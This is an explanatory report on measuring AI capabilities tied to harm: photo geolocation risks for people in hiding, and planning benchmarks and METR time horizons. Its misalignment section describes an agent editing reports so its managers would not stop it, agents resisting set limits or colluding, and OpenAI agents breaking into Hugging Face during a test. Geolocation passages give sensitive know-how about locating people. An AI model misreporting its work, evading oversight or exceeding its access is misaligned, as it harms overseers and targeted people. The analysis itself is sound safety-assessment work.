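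Larger models tend to know more geography, according to *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), but their knowledge is a compressed summary of their training text and is therefore out of date from the start. GPT-4's map of Hong Kong was missing stations for this reason, and a bigger model would also miss them unless it could look them up.

None of these benchmarks includes a puzzle like the walk around Hong Kong. GPT-4's failure there is poor evidence about current models, and general planning tests are a better guide. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested in the two large 2026 benchmarks, so an assessor should read the scores as a minimum for what the best systems can do.

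### Using such results in an assessment

*GPT4GEO* covers a wide range of tasks, which helps assessors choose which harms to test for. A developer worried only about street addresses might never think to ask about the semiconductor supply chain, but GPT-4's map of it showed that one prompt could bring together facts from many separate sources. The model's errors also help assessors identify which steps in a threat model might fail. If a plan depends on naming a village from its coordinates alone, the models tested so far would often get it wrong without tools.

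Developers should use regional results to decide whom the tests cover. The models do far worse in South Asia than in North America, so a global average would be a poor measure of the risk to dissidents from South Asia. Lower accuracy may protect some people, but it can also lead a pursuer to the wrong person's home.

An assessor also has to decide whether to allow tools. Testing without them shows what a model has learned, which is what *GPT4GEO* set out to measure. But the delivery agent could look up its routes, so its score with tools is the relevant one.

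These tests don't measure harm. The testers had no harmful purpose when they asked for routes and populations, so the results can't show whether a model would refuse to help a stalker. The testers also didn't compare people who had the model with people who had an ordinary map.

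## Measuring how well a model locates a photograph

To locate a balcony from a photograph of its view, a stalker needs a model that can recognise what is in the picture and connect it with a place. GPT-4V read maps badly in 2023, but photographs contain clues that maps leave out, such as shop signs and roof shapes. The best model scored 12% in one later test of image geolocation and 91% in another. Much of the difference comes from which photographs the testers chose and what they counted as a correct answer.

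### Locating images without special training

Early automatic methods relied on large collections of photographs with known locations. Grainge and colleagues describe systems that searched such a collection for the closest match to a new picture, and others that divided the earth into cells and learned to assign each picture to a cell.

General-purpose vision-language models learn from enormous amounts of text and images. Although nobody designed them to locate photographs, a model that can read a sign, recognise a style of building and recall where each is common has most of the skills required. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Words on signs suggested Indonesia or Malaysia, and the model then used a place name, a railway company's logo and a distant monument to identify Gambir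 station in Jakarta.

General models can outperform systems built for geolocation. On Im2GPS3k, a standard set of 3,000 photographs from Flickr, *SpotAgent* (2026) reports that its system placed 14.1% within 1 km of the true location. In the test by Grainge and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 19.1% of the same set within that distance. The photographs have been online for years, though, so GPT-4.1 may have been trained on some of them.

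Researchers ask a model to explain its guess, then sort the explanation into categories to find out which clues matter. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, found that GPT-4o most often mentioned roads, street layout, buildings and vegetation. Signs and written language helped both models and people a great deal. Vegetation helped much less, although GPT-4o used it better than people did.

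Zhang and Cheng did the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mentioned the style of buildings for 97% of the pictures. Its errors were smallest when it mentioned a station, bus stop or airport, and next smallest when it mentioned text. Its errors were large when it mentioned vehicles, probably in part because Google blurs number plates in its street photographs. These are only associations. A picture that shows a railway station probably also shows a city, and most things in a city are easier to locate.

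Several clues in a photograph can also point to the same place. *GeoCloak* (2026), which proposes editing photographs to mislead such models, describes a picture of Columbus, Ohio, that a model still located correctly after researchers removed the main clue. Cropping out a street sign before posting a picture may therefore protect someone less than she expects.

### Setting up a test

Testers usually collect photographs with known coordinates, strip out the metadata, ask the model for its best guess, calculate the distance error, and report the share of guesses that fall within set distances of the true location. Grainge and colleagues asked for a country, city, neighbourhood and exact place as well as coordinates, all in a fixed format so that a program could extract the numbers.

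Jay and colleagues tried to avoid pictures that a model had seen in training. They chose random points within 10 km of city centres in Google Street View, a collection of photographs taken along the world's roads, and pointed the camera in a random direction. Other testers take their own pictures, but once they publish them, later models may train on them.

Testers also have to decide how to treat missing answers. In *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o gave a usable address for 13% of the photographs and GPT-5 for 78%. The median error, which covers only the photographs for which each model gave a usable address, was 0.40 km for GPT-4o and 4.35 km for GPT-5. But GPT-5 placed 17.4% of all the photographs within 564 metres, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4o.

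A model that gives no answer may be unable to locate the photograph, or it may be refusing to, as OpenAI's o4-mini often did in the test by Grainge and colleagues. A capability test should record these cases separately, because a user may be able to get around a refusal but can't get a location that the model is unable to work out.

### Choosing the number to report

Many testers borrow a scoring formula from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a street scene:

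score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)

Here d is the distance error in kilometres. PRIV-LOC, the research project behind the study by Grainge and colleagues, also uses the formula in a public game of the same name, in which people compete against eight AI models. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the AI Security Institute fund the project, which aims to assess and reduce the privacy risks of image geolocation.

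The table shows what the formula gives at the five distances that researchers usually report.

| Distance error | Rough level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 4,997 |
| 25 km | city | 4,917 |
| 200 km | region | 4,373 |
| 750 km | country | 3,025 |
| 2,500 km | continent | 937 |

Increasing the error from 1 km to 25 km lowers the score by 80 points, or 1.6% of the maximum, but it increases the area a pursuer would have to search 625-fold, from about 3 square kilometres to nearly 2,000. The formula suits a game in which most players struggle to find the right country, but the score barely changes over the distances that matter most to someone in hiding.

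Suppose model A places half of its photographs within 1 km and misses the other half by 3,000 km, while model B is always off by 100 km. Model A averages about 2,830 points and model B about 4,680, even though model B's guesses are never close to the right street.

The same problem appears in real results, in a milder form. In Zhang and Cheng's test on 300 street panoramas, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4,725 points and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 averaged 4,595. The gap is less than 3%, but Gemini placed 49.0% of the panoramas within 1 km of their true locations, while Doubao placed only 31.7% that close.

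Average distance error can be a worse measure than the score, because a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's faster and cheaper model, had a larger average error than Doubao (296 km versus 213 km) but still placed 48.7% of the panoramas within 1 km. Zhang and Cheng suggest that models tend to be either very accurate or very wrong, depending on whether they find a decisive clue. If so, a single average does not describe their performance well.

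The share of photographs a model locates to within a fixed distance is easier to interpret, provided the distance fits the threat model. Even 1 km may be too large for measuring the risk from a stalker in a city, where a circle of that radius can contain thousands of homes. Luo and colleagues use 1,850 feet (564 metres), a radius that encloses about one square kilometre, because California's privacy law treats location data that precise as sensitive. The share of photographs placed in the correct country is a better measure of the risk from a government that only wants to know whether a dissident has left the country.

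### Street scenes, social media and private photographs

Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of photographs, two of them from Flickr. GPT-4.1 did best overall. It placed 61% of the pictures in GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 resembling social media posts, within 1 km of their true location, compared with 23.2% and 19.1% on the two Flickr sets. It did much worse on 500 street views drawn from a worldwide collection, placing only 11.6% correctly even with a looser threshold of 100 km.

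They infer that the models are better at identifying people's surroundings than places in general. A simpler explanation is that about 85% of the GPTGeoChat pictures contain text. A photograph of a restaurant with its name on the awning should be much easier to locate than one of a back garden, even though people post both. The 61% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about pictures with readable signs but a poor estimate for pictures without them.

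Zhang and Cheng's test was easier in at least two ways, which may help explain why their 49% on street views is so much higher than the 11.6%. They drew their scenes from the world's 1,000 most populous cities, and they joined four views into a panorama showing every direction. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Grainge and colleagues did not.

The test by Luo and colleagues resembles the stalker's problem more closely than either of these. They took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California, including selfies, pictures in and around homes, and pictures in which a reflection revealed the surroundings. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7% of the photographs within 564 metres, GPT-5 17.4%, and OpenAI's o3 14.7%. People without specialist experience who could search the internet placed 6.0%.

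Homes were harder for the models to locate than public places. The share of photographs placed within 564 metres was on average about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for portraits taken elsewhere, and almost 3 points lower still when a home picture was also a portrait. The results may nevertheless overstate how easily the models could locate a woman who knows that someone is looking for her, because the researchers took particular care to include identifiable features, such as house numbers and number plates, that she would probably leave out.

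A pursuer with a single picture would have a low chance of locating it with o3, which succeeds roughly one time in seven. The risk is greater for someone who posts every day, although ten pictures from the same balcony would mostly contain the same clues and so would not give the pursuer ten independent chances.

How accurately people locate photographs depends heavily on which photographs they are given. The median error was 37 km for people in the Californian test, where all the photographs came from one state, and 3,737 km for the eight volunteers in Jay and colleagues' test, who had to place photographs from 88 countries. A model's error in one test therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with a human error from another.

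### Captions, extra views and search tools

People usually post photographs with some text. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested ten models on KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 Korean street views. The models saw each picture alone, with a caption about everyday life, and with a caption like a social media check-in that revealed the place or the area.

With the picture alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 15.9% of the photographs within 1 km of their true locations. The everyday caption raised this only to 16.6%, and it made several other models slightly less accurate. With the revealing caption, Gemini reached 56.5%, and its share within 20 km rose from 42% to 98%. The comparison doesn't show how much the model contributed here, since a person with the caption and a map might have done as well. To find out, the testers would have needed to include a test with the caption but no picture.

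The models also tended to guess Seoul when the picture came from another Korean city. Someone who lives in the capital may therefore be easier to find than someone in a smaller city.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in three of these tests, so its results show how far the score of one model can move.

| Photographs | Tested by | Distance | Share located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoramas from large cities | Zhang and Cheng | 1 km | 49.0% |
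| Korean street views | Wang and colleagues | 1 km | 15.9% |
| Korean street views with a revealing caption | Wang and colleagues | 1 km | 56.5% |
| Private-style photographs in California | Luo and colleagues | 564 m | 19.7% |

Seeing more views of a place can also help. Jay and colleagues let models turn the Street View camera and revise their guesses. By the fifth guess, the average error had fallen by 28% for GPT-4o and 31% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With three guesses, an agent had a lower median error than published results for top GeoGuessr players, though not lower than that of PIGEON, a specialised geolocation system. A stalker cannot turn the camera in someone else's photograph, but could get a similar benefit if the person posted several pictures of the same street.

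In the same study, GPT-4o's average error rose from 793 to 1,470 km when it received results from Google Lens, which finds similar images on the web. Jay and colleagues attribute the increase to irrelevant results. They also report that the share of correct countries fell from 80% to under 4%, although half the guesses were still within 368 km. Many guesses that close should be in the right country, so part of the drop in country accuracy may be due to a fault in how the test recorded answers.

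*GEO-Detective* reports the opposite effect. Its agent filters the images it finds, reads the pages they come from, and compares them with the original picture. The agent was about 3 to 5% more accurate than o3 alone. The different results suggest that search can help a model that checks what it finds, and that an assessor should not dismiss a tool after one poor trial.

### Whether newer models do better

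Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often need to verify where a picture was taken, tests models on its own holiday photographs. In June 2025 it ran 500 tests on 25 photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. It repeated the test two months later with newer models, leaving out five pictures it had since published. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific location.

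*Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a Bellingcat article reprinted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower "Thinking" mode. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only system to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro both placed the photograph on a beach in France.

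Other testers have found GPT-5 stronger. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) puts it slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at geolocation. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5 placed 17.4% of their photographs within 564 metres, against 12.1% for o4-mini. However, GPT-5 also answered far more often. Among the photographs for which each model gave an address, the share placed within that distance was about 22% for both.

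Bellingcat used only twenty photographs, too few to rank the models reliably, and tried GPT-5 Pro on only five of them. Unlike the larger tests, however, Bellingcat's test used GPT-5 as a member of the public would, through an ordinary paid ChatGPT subscription. Luo and colleagues sent their photographs to the models through a programming interface with fixed settings. A company can change a consumer product's tools and settings without changing the model's name.

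More recent models show no steady improvement either. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on street scenes from GeoGuessr. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 90.4% of them, its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro for 91.2%, and GPT-5 for 88.4%. Three expert players, including the 2025 world champion, scored between 90% and 97%. Their lead is small, and they sometimes used a compass that the models lacked.

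Country accuracy could miss progress in locating photographs more precisely. *GeoAgent* (2026), in which models explore a scene before answering, found that Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city half the time. The median error was 688 km for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 996 km for people. Letting the models explore without limit did not meaningfully improve their results. Gemini's average error was above 900 km despite its median of 5 km, so it must have missed some places by thousands of kilometres.

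Flash and Haiku are the cheaper models in their families. Their results are weak evidence of how well the most capable systems of late 2026 perform, and those systems may well do better. A developer would have to test its own model rather than assume that an older model's figure still holds.

### Evidence that is not in the picture

A model can name the right place but give false reasons for it. To study this, Talreja and colleagues had the three expert players write 800 explanations for 500 scenes, each listing the details that led to the answer. Another AI model then scored how closely the vision-language models' explanations matched the experts', from 0 to 100.

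The experts' explanations matched each other with an average score of 57. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models, at 44. As a control, the researchers gave a language model the true location without the picture and asked it for an explanation, which scored 18. Two of the smaller open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL, scored 24 and 22 with the picture, so their explanations were hardly better than one made up without seeing it.

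Two people can recognise a place from different details, so a low score does not prove that a model made something up. But the researchers read the explanations and found clear fabrications, even from the best models. Some explanations cited road signs in a particular language that were not in the picture, or identified a building as an industrial complex in another country. Others included claims to have checked Google Maps or Google Earth, although the models had no access to tools. *FlagEval Findings Report* describes similar behaviour, with about 75% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning traces mentioning a web search.

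Zhang and Cheng describe a final stage in which Gemini 2.5 Pro uses Google Maps and Street View to confirm its guess, but they do not say that they gave it those tools. Talreja and colleagues found models whose explanations described using the same tools when the models had none, so Gemini's explanation may describe a stage that did not happen.

The rankings of clues are uncertain for the same reason, because they come from what models wrote about their own guesses. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes cases where models reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Signs plausibly still help models more than trees do, since people show the same pattern. An assessor could test this by removing the signs from a set of pictures and measuring how much the errors grow.

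When a model locates a photograph correctly but gives wrong reasons, the error matters more to a journalist, who needs evidence that readers can check, than to a stalker, who only needs the right address.

### What McAfee meant by "identified"

The highest figures come from McAfee, which sells protection against online scams. *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time* (2026) reports McAfee's tests of two freely available models on 21,236 public travel photographs. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 87% and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 30B scored 91%.

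McAfee counted an answer as correct if it named the right city and country. This is much easier than placing a photograph within 1 km, and less precise than the headline's phrase "your location" suggests. Travel photographs also tend to show landmarks and popular destinations, which McAfee says were easiest for the models to locate. In ABC7 Chicago's *AI scammers may use vacation photos to expose travelers' locations, experts warn* (2026), the company's technology chief described the result even more loosely, saying that 91% of the images contained "some clue" to the location.

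McAfee also tried photographs that its employees had never posted publicly. It says that accuracy dropped, but "not by much", and gives no percentage. That percentage would have been the most useful result, because a model could not have seen those photographs in training.

The company has a commercial interest in alarming travellers, and its article promotes its own products. But its standard suits the harm it describes, because a scammer who wants to send a convincing message about a suspicious card payment in Mexico needs to know only the country. The 91% figure is misleading when applied to a person in hiding, because finding them requires a more precise location.

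Gemma's 87% is also a useful check on the academic results. In the test by Grainge and colleagues, the same model named the right city only 2.3% of the time, and a smaller version of Gemma had identical scores on every measure. Easier photographs are unlikely to explain both the gap and the identical scores. Grainge and colleagues note that the Gemma models consistently failed to give direct predictions, and *GeoAgent* found that Gemma 3 27B beat Claude Haiku 4.5. The low scores probably reflect a failure to get answers out of the model, so a developer would be mistaken to take them as proof of safety.

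### Telling a good guess from a bad one

A model that is right 15% of the time is much more useful if its user can tell which answers are right. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five models to judge whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. When the models wrongly answered yes, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases.

The study measures the models' judgment with d′, a statistic that shows how well a model distinguishes true claims from false ones, regardless of any general tendency to say yes. A model that cannot tell them apart scores 0. A model with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward yes or no would be right about 69% of the time when true and false claims are equally common. None of the five models reached 1 at the precision Zhang and Wang think a real application needs.

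They tested claims that the user supplied. Bellingcat's experience suggests that models are no better at judging their own guesses, since even the best systems it tried sometimes pointed confidently to the wrong place.

A government that wants to locate exiles' photographs in bulk could lose much of the labour a model saves by having to check wrong addresses. If it ran 10,000 pictures through a model that performed as o3 did in California, it would receive about 8,080 addresses. About 1,470 would be within 564 metres of the true location, and the other 6,610 would be farther away. Analysts would have to check thousands of addresses by hand unless the model's confidence helped to separate the two groups.

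## Measuring how well a model plans

GPT-4 could describe a train journey from Serbia to Dublin, but it could not find the quickest walk among nine lettered points in Hong Kong. Most people would call both tasks planning. The word covers at least three abilities:

- writing a plausible plan, which a reader would find sensible
- finding a valid plan, in which every step is possible and the last one reaches the goal within the stated limits
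- carrying out a long task as an agent, which means acting on a plan, noticing when something goes wrong and changing course.

Plausible plans are the easiest to produce, because the web has many itineraries and project schedules for a model to imitate. They are also easy to overrate. A reader would probably not have noticed that GPT-4's bus trip across London sent the traveller to the wrong stop. Researchers therefore use a program that checks each step to test whether a plan is valid. Carrying out a long task is closest to the long-horizon planning on Shevlane and colleagues' list.

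### A problem with four blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) takes its tests from the puzzles that automated planning researchers use to compare their programs. The best known is Blocksworld, which has a table, some coloured blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down on the table or on another uncovered block.

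In one of the problems, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps:

1. Lift the yellow block off the orange one.
2. Put the yellow block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Place it on the red block.

A checking program tracks where everything is after each step. If a model left out step 2, the program would reject step 3, because the hand would still be holding the yellow block. GPT-4 gave a six-step plan that also moved the red block from the blue one to the table. This move was unnecessary but allowed, so the plan counted as correct. It would have failed a separate test that requires the shortest plan.

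GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems. When the testers gave it a list of actions and asked how the blocks would be arranged afterwards, it was right 31.8% of the time, which may explain much of its trouble with planning. In another test, they moved a block partway through a plan and asked for a new plan, and GPT-4 succeeded 48.1% of the time. This test comes closest to measuring how a model adapts to an obstacle, but the testers told GPT-4 what had changed, which an agent at work would have to notice for itself.

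### Planning a holiday

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests planning on a task closer to ordinary life. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. For each request, an agent has to search a closed database of nearly four million records for flights, restaurants and places to stay, then write an itinerary that stays within the budget and meets the traveller's other demands. The itinerary also has to make sense, so it can't, for example, include the same restaurant twice or ignore a hotel's minimum stay. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, which shows that all of them can be met.

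The best agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, produced a fully valid plan for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests. When the testers gave it all the information it needed, so that it didn't have to search, the rate rose to 4.4%. Some agents repeated the same failed search, and in one case the agent kept entering the wrong dates.

These scores make the plans look worse than they are. With the information supplied, GPT-4 Turbo met 80.6% of the common-sense requirements, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. That is close to the roughly 18% expected if each plan had an 80.6% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. A plan for something harmful would be unreliable for the same reason, although a person who can spot a faulty step can repair it.

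### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores rose sharply with models that reason at length before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024) gave 62.6% as the best Blocksworld score for an ordinary language model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that an early version of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the same problems.

PlanBench was by then too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) note in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. They generated 360 new problems from eight kinds of puzzle, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps, and checked every answer with a validation program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them. The strongest of three classical planners,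 programs written specifically for such puzzles, solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per problem. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Gemini's lead over the planners was uneven. It solved all 45 problems in one puzzle, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where a classical planner solved 34. Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan, as in the walk around Hong Kong. The planners also need only one ordinary processor core, while the models run on large clusters.

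Some recent scores are lower. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on PlanBench's Logistics problems, which involve moving packages by truck and plane. Gemini 3 Flash solved 96.8% and GPT-5.4 solved 49.3%, although an early version of o1 had solved 94% in 2024. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to plan worse than o1, so the test's set-up is a more likely cause. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan, and it could have marked down plans that were valid but different, like GPT-4's six-step plan. That can't fully explain GPT-5.4's score, because Gemini had the same grader.

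When La Malfa and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 translate each problem into a formal language and pass it to a classical planner, the model solved every Logistics problem. Anyone can use a classical planner, so an assessor who tests only the model alone may underestimate what a user could do with it.

In travel planning, *TriFlow* (2025) put GPT-4o inside a program that gathers facts, drafts an itinerary and corrects it in up to eight rounds. The combination produced a fully valid plan for 91.1% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by then, so the program probably accounts for much of the result. Results differ a good deal between such programs, however. Another one, *ATLAS* (2025), reached 44.4% on the same requests.

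Newer travel tests are more demanding. In *TREK* (2026), the strongest agent, GPT-5.6, produced a faultless itinerary for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 invented nothing in 94.9% of cases, and a traveller could physically have followed 86.3% of its plans. It lost marks mostly on the traveller's wishes, meeting all of them, stated and implied, in only 50.7% of cases.

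The 86.3% is the more useful figure for a threat model, because a person who wants to be at a certain place at a certain time will not care whether the restaurant suits his tastes. The figure still describes plans on paper. *VeriTrip* (2026) also compares the distance an itinerary covers with the length of the shortest possible tour of the same places. An assessor could use this measure to test whether newer models can solve problems like the Hong Kong walk.

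### Planning or recall

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because they suspected that models were retrieving plans from memory. In an everyday task, it is hard to tell whether a model has worked out a plan or has read something similar. So they also made versions that replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. "Pick up the block" might become an instruction to attack something, or a meaningless code. The rules stay the same, and a classical planner does equally well whether or not the names are changed.

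In early tests, ordinary language models solved only a few percent of the "Mystery Blocksworld" problems, which restate Blocksworld problems in misleading words. The o1 model solved 52.8% of them, compared with 97.8% of the original problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan* concluded that o1's performance was surprisingly good but not robust, since it fell quickly as plans grew longer.

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the experiment on their harder problems, using random strings. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

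| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 had no successes without familiar names. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes without them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6%.

Even with the names removed, Gemini often identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, in its reasoning from the puzzle's structure alone. It consistently recognised four of the eight puzzles and never recognised the other four. Removing the names lost it 7 of its 141 successes on the puzzles it did not recognise, and 7 of its 104 on those it did. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further on the unrecognised puzzles. This comparison relies on the model's written reasoning, which, as with photographs,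 may not be a full account of how it reached the answer.

Other evidence also suggests that models plan by reasoning, at least the Gemini models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro usually came close to the shortest plan. Its reasoning grew in length in proportion to the number of steps, as one would expect if it worked through them one at a time.

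However, Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by the well-known method of putting every block on the table and building the stacks from scratch. Applying a remembered method to a new problem falls somewhere between pure recall and searching for the best plan. An assessor does not need to decide how to classify it, because a method that produces a working plan for a problem nobody has written about gives the user something new.

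Every prompt in these puzzles states all the possible actions and what each one does. A delivery company manager or a person planning an attack has no such list, and the puzzles don't test whether a model plans equally well without one.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures whether they can carry out long tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how to calculate it:

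1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. One of the short ones is to pick out a certain type of file by its name, which takes about three seconds, and one of the long ones is to speed up a financial program, which takes about eight hours.
2. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. (The average is a geometric mean, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate it.) For tasks without a reliable human time, use an estimate.
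3. Have the AI agent attempt each task several times, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86 would have about an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person 20 minutes and about a 20% chance on one that takes 500 minutes.

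The invented model's 80% horizon is therefore a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. For the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs a plan to work the first time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended, and that agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes the success rate for tasks of that length as a group, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first suite of tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the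 rest.

The steps of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. This fits Shevlane and colleagues' idea of a plan with many interdependent steps.

### The trend to 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. GPT-4's was about four minutes, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, reached 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over those six years.

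Progress has been faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In March it corrected a calculation error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, the testers need many tasks that the model fails, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer. The figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower limit, so the chart can no longer show how quickly the best models are improving.

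The figures are rough even below 16 hours. People's times on the same task vary, and some tasks have only an estimated time. METR (2026) says in a note on its modelling assumptions that correcting for this might shorten the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that uses METR's data, finds that the time a task takes people is a fairly good predictor of how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink at tasks of two to 30 minutes. METR also has to check whether agents cheat, since that can inflate a horizon.

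A longer horizon does not necessarily mean better planning. An agent also needs to write code, use tools and recover from mistakes, and improvement in any of these would lengthen its horizon. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts by two older models and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
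| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning caused fewer than a fifth of the failures for either model. The biggest change was that o1 almost never repeated failed actions. Its failures were on harder tasks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But half of them came from giving up too early, which suggests that a more persistent model could have completed more of the tasks without planning any better.

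### Plans that leave the computer

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The instructions are clear, and a program can score the result. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where feedback was unclear or the agent had to search for information. Performance on these tasks was improving at a similar rate, however.

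Time horizons vary widely between fields. METR's note on their limits (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models see poorly. If that ratio held for a model with a five-hour horizon in software, its horizon for such work would be only three to eight minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as exceptions to the rule that tasks people finish quickly are easy for AI.

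A model's time horizon on software tasks therefore can't be converted into a measure of how well it plans a journey or an attack. An agent that writes faulty code can usually run it, read the error message and try again, but someone who misses a ferry or alerts a guard at a locked door can't undo the mistake. None of METR's figures measures how well a model handles such mistakes.

This weakness offers less protection than it might seem to, because people can do the physical part for the model. The delivery agent sends instructions by software, and drivers carry them out. A person who misuses a model can carry out the steps himself, see what happens, and tell the model when something goes wrong. In both cases, the relevant test would pair the model with a person and measure how much of the task they can complete together.

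### Why long plans matter for misalignment

A misaligned model has little opportunity to pursue its own goals if it can only answer single questions. Longer tasks give it more opportunity.

An agent on a long task has to choose sub-goals, smaller aims that serve the main one. Many sub-goals, such as getting access to another system or avoiding interruption, are useful for almost any task. The delivery agent edited reports because they would have led its managers to stop it, and it didn't need a preference for deception to do so. An agent that is good enough at finding sub-goals can therefore arrive at harmful ones from a harmless instruction.

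The second reason is persistence. An agent that gives up at the first refusal rarely does lasting damage. But developers want agents that keep trying, and o1's most common failure was giving up too early. Training an agent to keep trying could also make it less willing to accept a limit that someone set on purpose.

Agents can also coordinate. Shevlane and colleagues listed collusion between AI systems among the behaviours to test for. A time horizon describes one agent working alone, so it could greatly understate what several hundred agents can do if they divide the work.

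### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

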